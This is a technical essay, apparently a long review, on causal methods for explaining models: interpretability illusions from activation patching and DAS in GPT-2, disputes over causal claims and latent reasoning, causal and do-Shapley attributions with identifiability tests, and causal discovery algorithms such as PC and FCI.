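The paper's smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input x. The hidden units have values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and the output is 2h₂ + h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no connection to the output. h₂ is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

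| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with h₃ patched from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched from input 5 along an equal mix of h₁ and h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the two inputs differ along the mixed direction only because h₁ differs. The patch spreads that difference over both units, which activates h₂. The output matches what a successful patch should give, even though the patch does not change h₃.

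Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, a language model that completes "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how the model tracks the position of the repeated name and found no significant contribution from one block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to find a direction there that seemed to carry the position. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger reduction reverses it.

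| Location | Whole state | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 block | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Main pathway after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the layer 8 block, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself. Replacing the whole block slightly strengthened the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. The direction in the main pathway passed the same checks, and the researchers consider it faithful to the model's computation.

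Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that h₃, the obviously correct answer in the small network, fails the test of removing the part of a direction that has no effect on the output. Patching h₃ from input 5 into input 1 gives 5, but only 1.8 after that part is removed. They also note that patching the layer 8 direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything.

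The objection to the test is sound, and Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between the three units is artificial in the small network. Describing its hidden layer with rotated axes would make the "illusory" direction the faithful one, but they argue that in a real model such a rotation would have to mix separate components. The low rate of changed answers is a less serious problem, since several components often contribute to one answer. Whatever we call the layer 8 direction, its effect doesn't show that the block normally carries the name's position.

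In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) propose comparing the effect of the learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state at the same location, which doesn't require settling the dispute. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole. A single direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other directions together push the output the opposite way. In the small network, the equal mix of h₁ and h₂ raises the output by 4, the difference between them lowers it by 4, and h₃ raises it by 4. The total is 4, which matches the effect of the whole patch, but a method that rewards large effects won't necessarily report the part that cancels.

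Across six small language models, patching the whole state had no clear positive effect at 4,630 locations. DAS changed the output at 4,300 of them, mostly by small amounts. Training DAS to match the effect of the whole-state patch, with nothing else changed, removed most of the excess effect. A larger effect from a learned direction may therefore reflect how the direction was trained, and isn't better evidence that it is the right one.

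Simpler patches can also activate pathways that natural inputs don't use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) built a small network with two classes, A and B, and added the average difference between the classes to the activations of a B input. The output switched to A, but only because the patch activated a unit that is inactive for every natural input of either class. As with spliced rows of data, the network was responding to a state that does not normally occur. They show that several popular methods commonly produce such states, but that these are not always harmful, since some differences from natural activations do not affect the behaviour under study.

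An effect may not match the concept's name even when it arises through a normal path. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction for moral content in 14 models. When the prompt included a question about what kind of matter something was, adding the direction made moral words more likely, which fits its name. Without that question, adding it lowered the models' evaluations of both moral and non-moral content, so the direction seems to carry mostly a negative tone.

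### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers should state exactly which quantity they claim to know, then check whether their evidence can determine it. They apply Pearl's distinction between association, intervention and counterfactuals to a model that refuses harmful requests.

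| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | The layer contains information about refusal | The layer produces refusals |
| Overwriting the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new kinds of prompt |
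| A change makes the model refuse one prompt that it had answered | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change works for other prompts |

Calling something "the refusal mechanism" is a particularly strong claim because it implies that there is only one. A patch can show that changing some components is enough to alter the behaviour, but changing others might alter it too. Showing that the behaviour depends on the patched components takes a different experiment, such as disabling them, and a backup path may then produce the behaviour instead.

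Joshi and colleagues argue that success on one task is useful elsewhere only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They are responding to some researchers' view that a method only has to work on a well-chosen practical task. Ruling out such explanations matters most for safety, where people rely on a method in situations that nobody tested.

They also compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence for each claim. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They treat this as a sign of unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, since a verb such as "encodes" can mean either that information is present or that the model uses it.

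Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked whether ten papers stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. For activation patching, these include that the patch doesn't activate a dormant path and that the chosen components account for all the relevant paths. One person coded the papers, which were selected to cover four kinds of method. None had a section dedicated to such assumptions, though six discussed them partially. Five treated a score, such as the size of a patch's effect, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the claim's assumptions. Three more did so with caveats.

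Two people then coded 30 papers, using only titles, abstracts and basic details such as venue and year. Again they found no dedicated section. Between 19 and 26 papers used a score in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders agreed poorly on whether a paper partially disclosed its assumptions, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.26 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

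Lin and Liu call the absence of dedicated sections on assumptions their robust finding, but an abstract can't show whether the full paper has one. The evidence on full papers comes from a non-random sample of ten, coded by one person. Requiring a dedicated section is also a strict standard, because a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. The audit makes it plausible that disclosure is often poor, but doesn't establish how common the problem is.

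Their remedy doesn't depend on those counts. They propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

### Patterns in hidden reasoning

Latent reasoning models show why such checks matter. A language model usually reasons by writing out steps in words, but these models instead feed internal vectors, called latent thoughts, back into themselves. Nobody can read these vectors directly, so researchers have looked for patterns in them. In a model called Coconut, they reported signs of a search that explores several paths through a graph at once. In another, CODI, they decoded intermediate results of arithmetic problems and concluded that the model uses its latent thoughts as a scratchpad.

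Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, retrained Coconut and CODI from GPT-2 Small and added controls. One control kept Coconut's staged training but used fixed learned tokens instead of feeding vectors back. It showed the same search-like pattern, so the pattern doesn't depend on feedback. Mixing up Coconut's training stages while keeping the feedback reversed the pattern. In arithmetic, decoding the fixed-token control yielded correct intermediate results more often than decoding CODI.

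They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy.

| Model | Graph task | Graph task, thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, stages mixed | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Fixed-token control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut shows a search-like pattern on the graph task, where removing its thoughts makes almost no difference. On arithmetic, it loses most of its accuracy when they are removed. Looking at the pattern alone would not have shown this contrast.

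Removing the thoughts doesn't prove that they had no influence while present, because the model may solve the problem another way without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore amplified the directions in the thoughts to which the model's error was most sensitive. On the graph task, strongly amplifying these directions changed the answers of Coconut and the fixed-token control far more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that influence is a matter of degree. But they acknowledge that some of these changes may only show how the models respond to very unusual states, because they amplified directions by up to 100 times. The main experiments also used small models that were trained separately for each task and had six thoughts.

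### What full access does and doesn't replace

Despite these problems, people who study networks need far fewer assumptions than social scientists do. An economist can't rerun a worker's life without their degree, and rarely knows every cause of wages. A network's code specifies every path from input to output. Researchers can keep the input fixed, change one activation and run the network again, so they observe the same case under both conditions and don't have to assume that there is no hidden confounder. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for two aligned inputs of equal length, copying a standard language model's whole state at one layer from one run into the other has exactly the same effect as replacing the input.

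This reply is right about claims that name an exact change to the activations. Running the network again with that change shows whether such a claim is true, so Joshi and colleagues seem too pessimistic here in regarding counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable. Full access also makes other doubts easy to investigate, because researchers can patch the whole state for comparison, try random directions, or repeat the test on new prompts.

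The reply is weaker when the claim names a concept, because "sentiment" is not a variable in the network's code. Researchers have to connect it to activations through examples, and those examples can be confounded. Joshi and colleagues note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the examples, the data can't separate them. A good match between a network and a proposed algorithm isn't conclusive either. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) cites a 2025 result that every network matches every algorithm if researchers allow any mapping between the two. The paper therefore restricts the mapping to linear directions and counts only the effect beyond what simpler controls achieve.

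Full access to a network also does not give access to the process that generated its training data. Model A and model B produce the same table, so a classifier trained on that table would have the same weights whichever model generated the data. No patch could therefore show whether changing X in the world would change Y.

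## How much of the causal graph must be known?

A causal graph can supply causal information that the data lack, but analysts rarely know the complete graph. Attribution methods vary in how much causal knowledge they require. Marginal Shapley values require none, but they leave out effects that pass from one real feature to another. To include these indirect effects, an analyst has to know something about which features affect which.

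### A partial causal order

The least demanding methods need only a partial causal order, such as "season comes before temperature". In 2019 Frye, Feige and Rowat used such an order to define asymmetric Shapley values. These average a feature's credit only over sequences in which known causes are added before their effects, while ordinary Shapley values average over all sequences. Season is always added before temperature, so season gets the credit for temperatures typical of the time of year, and temperature gets credit only for being unusually high or low. Features whose causal order is unknown can be added in either order.

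Asymmetric Shapley values still use the conditional value function, so a feature can get credit for another feature's effect merely because the two share a hidden cause. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, kept all the orders and changed the value function instead:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues set only a program's inputs. Heskes and colleagues set the real features, so the features they don't set can change in response before the program reads them. They call the results causal Shapley values.

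To calculate v(S), the analyst has to know how the left-out features respond. This takes two pieces of information. The analyst first sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order, with features that can't be ordered in the same group. Then, for each group of two or more, the analyst decides whether its features depend on each other because of a hidden common cause or because they influence each other. The formula has one factor for each group g:

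P(X_rest | do(X_S = x_S)) = ∏_{g confounded} P(X_{g,rest} | X_{pa(g)}) × ∏_{g mutual} P(X_{g,rest} | X_{pa(g)}, x_{g,S}).

Here X_{g,rest} are the left-out features in the group, x_{g,S} are the case's values on the kept ones, and X_{pa(g)} are the features in earlier groups that affect this group. If the features in a group influence each other, setting one of them changes the others, so that group's factor includes x_{g,S}. If a hidden cause links them instead, setting one doesn't change the others, and x_{g,S} is left out. Every factor on the right is observational, so the analyst can estimate it from data.

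Putting all the features in one group gives the marginal Shapley values if the group is treated as confounded, and the conditional ones if its features are assumed to influence one another. The two value functions from the earlier debate therefore correspond to opposite assumptions about whether the real features influence one another.

### The same data under four causal structures

Heskes and colleagues use obesity (X1) and sleep apnoea (X2), a breathing disorder, as an example. Suppose both have an average of 0, and people with obesity x1 have an average apnoea score of 0.5·x1. A model predicts tiredness as f = 2·X2, without using obesity. For a patient with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, the prediction is 6.

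Three of the four values of v don't depend on the causal structure: v(∅) = 0, v({2}) = 6 and v({1,2}) = 6. The remaining one, v({1}), is the average prediction after setting obesity to 2. If a hidden genetic cause produces both conditions, setting obesity leaves apnoea at its average, so v({1}) = 0 and

φ_1 = ½(0 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 0.

If obesity and apnoea influence each other, apnoea rises to an average of 0.5 × 2 = 1. Then v({1}) = 2 and

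φ_1 = ½(2 − 0) + ½(6 − 6) = 1.

The table gives the attribution for obesity under each method. Apnoea gets the rest of the 6.

| True structure | Marginal | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obesity causes apnoea | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Apnoea causes obesity | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden common cause | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marginal and conditional columns never change, because those methods use no causal information. The asymmetric values are the same whether the two conditions share a hidden cause or influence each other. Causal Shapley values correctly assign obesity a value of zero when the two conditions only share a cause.

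Even a correct causal Shapley value is not the effect of an intervention. In the first row, setting obesity to 2 raises the average prediction by 2, but its causal Shapley value is 1 because in half of the orders apnoea joins before obesity, which then adds nothing. The asymmetric value equals the effect here because obesity always joins first.

Asymmetric values have a different weakness. They can change when the analyst adds a causal arrow whose effect has zero strength. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 when two binary features differ and 0 when they match. If the features are independent and each equals 1 with probability 1/2, both get an attribution of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4.

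Heskes and colleagues also explained a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared an October day and a December day in 2012, both at about 13 °C, for which the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature, although 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. Asymmetric Shapley values attributed them mostly to season, and causal Shapley values gave credit to both season and temperature. The causal explanation is the most natural of the three, but nobody knows the correct attributions. It also depends on the convenient assumption that temperature, humidity and wind influence each other, which Heskes and colleagues made because they did not know how these variables were related.

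The formula doesn't cover a group whose features both influence each other and share a hidden cause. Obesity and apnoea could easily be such a pair. The formula also assumes that no hidden cause links features in different groups. Handling either case requires a more detailed graph.

### A full graph with hidden common causes

Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, start from a full causal graph, in which two-headed arrows mark the hidden common causes. They also allow Y to be an outcome in the world, whose equation nobody knows, as well as the output of a program. Their do-Shapley values use the value function

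v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)].

For a program's output, these are the causal Shapley values under another name. Jung and colleagues justify them with four axioms, measuring Y from its average so that E[Y] = 0:

- **Perfect assignment:** the attributions add up to the expected outcome when every feature is set to its value in the case.
- **Causal irrelevance:** a feature gets zero if setting it never changes the distribution of Y, whichever other features are also set.
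- **Causal symmetry:** two features get equal attributions if setting one always gives the same distribution of Y as setting the other, whichever other features are also set.
- **Causal approximation:** for each set S, the attributions of its features add up to approximately E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. The attributions minimise a weighted sum of the squared errors over all sets.

They prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy all four. The proof settles how to divide the effects among the features, but the analyst still has to find the effects.

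That means working out v(S) for all 2^d sets of d features, and some of them may not be identifiable. Jung and colleagues show that v(S) is identifiable for every set if no feature is connected to its child by a path of two-headed arrows. A child is a variable that the feature directly causes, either another feature or Y. The path can pass through other variables, so if X1 directly causes X2, the path X1 ↔ X3 ↔ X2 violates the condition just as X1 ↔ X2 does.

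Suppose exercise (X1) and diet (X2) both affect blood pressure (Y), and a hidden interest in health affects both exercise and diet. The arrows are X1 → Y, X2 → Y and X1 ↔ X2. This graph passes, because the two-headed arrow doesn't connect either feature to its child, Y. Now suppose exercise also affects diet, which adds the arrow X1 → X2. Diet is now a child of exercise, and the two-headed arrow connects them, so the graph fails.

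| Features set | Graph that passes | Graph that fails |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Σ_z E[Y \| x1, X2 = z] · P(X2 = z) | Not identifiable |
| X2 | Σ_z E[Y \| X1 = z, x2] · P(X1 = z) | Same formula |
| Both | E[Y \| x1, x2] | Same formula |

Only one entry is missing, but both Shapley values depend on it. For example, let X1 and X2 replace X and Y in models A and B from the start, and let the average of the new outcome equal X2. The two models produce identical data, but X2 copies X1 90% of the time in model A, while both depend on a hidden coin in model B. For a case where both features are 1, v({1}) is 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B. The do-Shapley values for X1 and X2 are therefore 0.2 and 0.3 in model A, but 0 and 0.5 in model B.

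A hidden cause of Y doesn't always break the condition. In Pearl's smoking example, a hidden gene links smoking to cancer, but smoking directly affects only tar, so the graph meets the condition. The simulated subscription data don't meet it, because discounts directly affect renewal and hidden product need also links the two. Jung and colleagues use the same example but assume the company has recorded product need.

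### Checking single features instead of every set

Jung and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the graph W1 → W2 → X → Y, with W1 ↔ X and W1 ↔ Y, the path X ↔ W1 ↔ Y connects X to its child Y, which violates the condition, yet all the do-Shapley values are identifiable. The ID algorithm, which Shpitser and Pearl proved complete in 2006, can test exactly whether the effect of any one set of features is identifiable, but with 20 features there are more than a million sets to test.

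Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026) prove in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* that if E[Y | do(X_j = x_j)] is identifiable for each of the d features, then v(S) is identifiable for all 2^d sets of features. Jung and colleagues define do-Shapley values as identifiable only if every v(S) is, so each single-feature effect must also be identifiable. An analyst with 20 features therefore needs 20 tests, one for each feature.

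The proof uses a structure called a hedge, which is present in the graph whenever an effect is not identifiable. A hedge consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other. Two-headed arrows connect the variables within each group, and the ordinary arrows in both groups lead to the same final variables, which influence Y. The intervention sets at least one variable in the larger group but none in the smaller one. In the exercise example, the larger group is {exercise, diet} and the smaller group is {diet}. The data can't show how much of the association between exercise and diet comes from the arrow between them and how much from their hidden cause.

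Suppose the effect of some set of features isn't identifiable, so there is a hedge. Witter and colleagues show that the hedge must include at least one feature that either belongs to the set or can reach Y only through the set. They then intervene on that feature alone. The feature is still in the hedge's larger group and not in its smaller one. The final variables could influence Y with the whole set fixed, and they still can with only this feature fixed. The same hedge therefore makes this feature's effect unidentifiable. If every single feature passes the test, then the effect of every set of features is identifiable.

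Many of the 2^d sets also have the same effect. In the chain X1 → X2 → Y, setting both features has the same effect as setting X2 alone, because X1 affects Y only through X2. Witter and colleagues put such sets in one class and calculate v once for each class. The smallest set in a class contains only features with a path to Y that avoids the rest of the set. The largest also includes every feature whose paths to Y all pass through the smallest set. A chain of 20 features has 1,048,576 sets but only 21 classes, counting the empty set. If every feature directly affects Y, each set is its own class, so grouping saves no calculations.

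Across 156 real datasets, the number of classes was often far below 2^d. When Witter and colleagues allowed enough calculations to cover every class, their error fell to the limits of computer arithmetic. Standard estimators still had visible errors with twice as many calculations. Witter and colleagues learned the graphs from the data and then treated them as true, so the experiments test how accurately the attributions were calculated but not whether they were causally correct.

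### One trained model instead of many formulas

Identifiability guarantees that a formula exists for each v(S), but the formulas can differ from set to set, and each may need several prediction models of its own. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, replace them with a single causal model:

1. Write down the assumed graph, including any hidden common causes.
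2. Give each variable an adjustable equation, such as a neural network, whose inputs are the variable's causes in the graph and random noise.
3. Train all the equations until the model generates data with the same distribution as the real data.
4. For each set S, replace the equations for its features with the case's values, generate many new cases, and average Y.

In one example, age affects education, both affect seniority, and all three affect salary. To calculate v for education alone, we set education in the trained model's inputs, leave age as it was and let seniority change in response. Conditional Shapley values would also change the distribution of ages, even though education doesn't affect age. Marginal Shapley values would leave seniority unchanged.

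If v(S) is identifiable, a model that has the right graph and reproduces the data will give the correct v(S), even if its trained equations differ from the true ones. If v(S) is not identifiable, the trained model still produces a number, but that number depends on arbitrary details of training. For example, a model trained on the table from models A and B, with a bow pattern as its graph, could end up as A, B or something in between. The analyst therefore has to test identifiability separately.

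Parafita and colleagues simulated data with known equations, repeating the experiment 30 times, and compared four types of trained model. The types that fitted the data better also gave more accurate do-Shapley values, and a simple linear model did badly. Marginal values were far from the true do-Shapley values. The conclusions held when one common cause was hidden, as long as the graph marked that cause.

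They also used an earlier form of the grouping by equivalent sets. In random graphs with up to 20 features, it made the calculation about ten times as fast as evaluating every set, and twice as fast as simply storing results for reuse. In sparse graphs with a tenth of the possible arrows, it removed about 90% of the evaluations. The saving was smaller in a test with 100 features, where explaining one case took 21 minutes instead of 26.

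### When the graph is wrong

Whether a quantity is identifiable depends on the assumed graph, and none of these tests checks whether that graph is correct. If the graph is wrong, the quantity can pass every test and the analyst can still get a precise but wrong estimate.

In the linear discount example, raising the discount by one unit raises renewal by 0.5, but hidden product need makes the fitted slope −1.0. If an analyst draws an arrow from discount to renewal but forgets the two-headed arrow, the effect will pass the identifiability test. For a customer whose discount is one unit above average, the do-Shapley value will then be −1.0 instead of 0.5. With 10,000 customers and normally distributed variables, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.03 to −0.97. A trained causal model with this graph can reproduce the data perfectly, so checking the fit would not reveal the missing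 arrow. With the two-headed arrow included, the effect would have failed the test.

Parafita and colleagues warn that their method is sensitive to errors in the graph, and Witter and colleagues suggest the problem for future work. Martin and Haufe write that finding a valid graph usually isn't simple and often takes expert knowledge. They also write that assuming hidden causes are uncorrelated is typically an oversimplification.

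A few studies have tested what happens when the graph is wrong. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes an attribution method that moves gradually from a baseline input to the case being explained. As a feature changes, the features it causes change with it, according to a graph the analyst supplies. In simulations with the correct graph and equations, the method ranked features with no causes of their own almost exactly by their true effects. Causal Shapley values did nearly as well, and conditional Shapley values did much worse.

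They then introduced errors into the graph in a simulation of gene activity in which a known group of genes drives the others. The score measures how well the attributions identify the driving genes, with 0 for a random ranking and 100 for a perfect one. The score was 97.8 with the correct graph.

| Change to the arrows among the driving genes | 25% of arrows | 50% of arrows | 75% of arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
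| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False arrows added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

Reversing a quarter of the arrows did more harm than removing half of them. Damage to the arrows among background genes made almost no difference. Michiels and colleagues suggest that false arrows do little harm because they match no real dependence, so training shrinks their weights towards zero.

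Drawing an arrow whenever in doubt, as that explanation suggests, is unsafe if hidden common causes are possible. Two features that share a hidden cause are statistically dependent, and a model will use a false arrow between them to fit that dependence. In the apnoea example, drawing an arrow from obesity to apnoea when the two only share a cause raises obesity's causal Shapley value from 0 to 1.

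Errors in the graph seem to affect the sizes of effects more than their ranking. *CAFÉ* (2025) presents a method for testing whether a trained model still reflects something it was meant to forget. Its ranking scores on two test networks were 0.936 and 0.951 with the correct graphs, and never fell below 0.89 after random changes to 5–20% of the graph. But the average error in effect sizes roughly doubled when 20% of the graph was wrong. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026), which also uses a graph to restrict the order in which features are added, reports a similar pattern in census data on income. Many single changes to unimportant arrows left the attributions almost the same, with a correlation above 0.97, while removing critical arrows shifted them much more. The true attributions in that data are unknown, so the result shows only that the attributions were stable, not that they were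 accurate.

These results are encouraging for an analyst who makes a few random mistakes in a large graph and only needs a ranking. Real mistakes are less likely to be random, because people tend to leave out causes that nobody measured or thought of. Michiels and colleagues came closest to testing this when they dropped one of a feature's two causes from the graph. The typical error in the indirect effects was about 75% of their size, compared with 29% in a similar test with all the causes included. Much of the increase arose because the missing cause's own contribution disappeared. They also note that a more flexible model can't correct for a confounder missing from the graph, because the method attributes the confounder's influence to the direct effect of the feature it acts on.

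## What can data reveal about the graph when hidden causes are allowed?

The methods in the previous section require the analyst to draw the causal graph. Causal discovery algorithms try to learn it from the data. They can't learn it from two variables without further assumptions, because models A and B fit the same table. More variables can help, because different graphs imply different patterns of independence among the variables.

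### Independence as a clue to the graph

Suppose X causes Y, Y causes W, and the graph has no other arrows. X and W are associated overall but not among cases with the same value of Y, so they are conditionally independent given Y. If X and W are instead separate causes of Y, which makes Y a collider, they are unrelated overall but associated among cases with the same value of Y.

The second pattern rules out the chain from X to W, but the first doesn't establish it. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) lists three graphs that imply the first pattern even with no hidden causes: X → Y → W, X ← Y → W and X ← Y ← W. Suppose the slope of Y on X is 0.8 and the slope of W on Y is 0.5. The effect of X on W is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in the first graph and zero in the other two. If the relations are linear and the variables are normally distributed, all three graphs can produce the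 same distribution of data. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and independence tests can't distinguish them however large the sample.

Inferring a graph from independences also requires faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and none from effects that happen to cancel. In the linear discount example, hidden product need lowers the fitted slope by 1.5. If the true effect of a discount were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the slope would be zero. An algorithm that assumed faithfulness would then wrongly rule out both an effect of discounts on renewal and a shared cause.

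In practice, near-cancellation is a more serious problem than exact cancellation. *A theoretical study of Y structures for causal discovery* (Mani, Spirtes and Cooper, 2012) notes that in linear or discrete models, the parameter values that violate faithfulness have measure zero, so randomly chosen values would almost never violate it.

### From PC to FCI

The PC algorithm, which takes its name from its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, assumes that no two measured variables share a hidden cause. It works as follows:

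1. Connect every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test each connected pair for independence, first without holding anything fixed, then given one other variable, then given two, and so on. If a test finds independence, remove the line and record which variables the test held fixed.
3. Find two unconnected variables that both connect to a third. If the test that separated them did not hold the third variable fixed, the third is a collider, so point both lines at it.
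4. Give a direction to any other line that can point only one way without creating a new collider or a cycle.

The remaining lines stay undirected. With the chain pattern, PC connects X to Y and Y to W but can't orient either line.

Fast Causal Inference (FCI) also starts by removing lines, but it allows for hidden common causes. A line between two variables may mean that one causes the other, that they share a hidden cause, or both. FCI therefore returns a partial ancestral graph (PAG), which has a mark at each end of every line. A tail at a variable means that it causes the variable at the other end, directly or through others, and an arrowhead means that it doesn't. A circle means that some graphs with the same independences have a tail there and others have an arrowhead.

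| Edge in the PAG | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X → Y | X causes Y. They may also share a hidden cause. |
| X ↔ Y | Neither causes the other, and they share a hidden cause. |
| X o→ Y | Y does not cause X. X may cause Y, they may share a hidden cause, or both. |
| X o–o Y | Either may cause the other, they may share a hidden cause, or both. |

The simulated subscription data show why the circles matter. Hidden product need links bug reports to renewal, and the economy affects renewal separately. Suppose an analyst has only bug reports, the economy and renewal. Bug reports and the economy are independent, but they become associated among customers with the same renewal outcome. PC makes renewal a collider:

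bug reports → renewal ← economy.

The first arrow represents an effect that doesn't exist. FCI returns

bug reports o→ renewal ←o economy,

which leaves open whether either feature causes renewal. As Mani and colleagues explain, this V-shaped pattern establishes only that the variable in the middle does not cause the other two.

### A pattern that rules out hidden confounding

With a fourth variable, it is sometimes possible to rule out a hidden common cause. Suppose the discount X depends on two recorded variables, W₁ and W₂, which might describe a promotion and a sales office's policy. W₁ and W₂ are independent and affect renewal Y only through the discount:

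X = W₁ + W₂ + dU + h

Y = 0.5X + 3U + e.

U is hidden product need, h and e are noise, and all three are independent with variance 1. If d = −1, product need is a confounder, as before. A regression of renewal on the other three recorded variables then gives

Y = −1.0X + 1.5W₁ + 1.5W₂ + error.

W₁ and W₂ have nonzero coefficients even though they have no direct effect on renewal. Among customers with the same discount, those who got it during a promotion would have received a smaller one without the promotion, so they probably need the product more. Holding the discount fixed therefore links the promotion to product need, and through that need to renewal.

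If d = 0, the sales staff ignore product need and there is no confounder. The coefficients are then 0.5 for the discount and zero for W₁ and W₂, so W₁ and W₂ are independent of renewal given the discount. They would not be independent of it if a hidden cause linked the discount and renewal. They would also not be independent if renewal caused the discount, because the discount would then be a collider between renewal and both W₁ and W₂.

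Mani and colleagues call this a Y structure, after the shape of its graph. They explain that under faithfulness, X causes Y with no confounder between them in every graph with these independences, including graphs with hidden variables. The ordinary slope of 0.5 is then the effect. The arrows from W₁ and W₂ into X are less certain, since hidden causes could account for them.

Researchers call an arrow X → Y in a PAG "visible" when the surrounding edges guarantee that X and Y have no hidden confounder. In the simplest case, some third variable has an edge pointing into X and no edge to Y. If the arrow isn't visible, X and Y may still have a hidden confounder, so an arrow alone doesn't justify treating the slope as the effect.

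Even a Y structure has a counterpart with the same data and different effects, as the proof by Bareinboim and colleagues implies. With d = 0, the discount is W₁ + W₂ + h. Suppose renewal is instead

Y = 0.5(W₁ + W₂ + h) + 3U + e.

The data are exactly the same, but now the discount has no effect. Faithfulness excludes this model because W₁, W₂ and h would have to affect renewal in exactly the same proportions as they affect the discount. The data can therefore rule out confounding only if we assume faithfulness.

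Three variables, W, X and Y, can be enough to identify the effect of X on Y if the analyst already knows that neither X nor Y causes W. If W is associated with Y but independent of it given X, then X causes Y without confounding, and P(Y | do(X)) = P(Y | X). Versteeg, Zhang and Mooij (2022) show in *Local Constraint-Based Causal Discovery under Selection Bias* that this inference fails under selection bias, which arises when a case's chance of entering the data depends on the variables under study. Their example is a laboratory culture in which the fastest-growing cells take over before anyone measures gene activity. If two genes both help cells grow, their activity can be associated among the surviving cells even if neither gene affects the other.

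Versteeg and colleagues searched all three-variable graphs by computer and found no pattern of independences that could establish causation under selection bias, even with this kind of background knowledge. They also proved that the four-variable Y structure remains valid.

### Finding the causes of a classifier's output

Hidden confounding is hard to avoid when an explanation uses concepts, because nobody can be sure that the list of concepts is complete. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (first posted in 2020, revised in January 2025), Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser address this problem by running FCI on the concept labels and the model's predictions, with the added background knowledge that a prediction cannot cause anything in the image. An outside auditor who has the model's predictions can use the method without access to the model itself.

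They first give an example of what can go wrong with Shapley values when a concept is missing. The model's output is

μ₀Z₁Z₃ + μ₁Z₁ + μ₂Z₂,

where the three concepts are correlated. In a case where Z₁ equals its average, its marginal Shapley value is −½μ₀·Cov(Z₁, Z₃). If the analyst omits Z₃, the formula becomes (z₁ − E[Z₁])(μ₀z₃ + μ₁), which is zero in the same case. With μ₀ = 2 and a covariance of 0.5, the attribution changes from −0.5 to 0, although Z₁ does affect the output. Confounding isn't the only reason for the change, because the second calculation also divides the credit among two concepts instead of three, with Z₃ held at its actual value.

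They ran a clearer test on simulated black-and-white images containing circles, triangles, horizontal bars and vertical bars. A binary label made both kinds of bar more likely, vertical bars made horizontal bars more likely, and horizontal bars and circles each made triangles more likely. A neural network detected the shapes, and a logistic regression trained on 20,000 images used these detections to predict the label. The regression's weights were 1.56 for horizontal bars and 1.28 for vertical bars, but only 0.09 for circles and 0.07 for triangles. The predictions, which were 78% accurate, therefore depended almost entirely on the bars.

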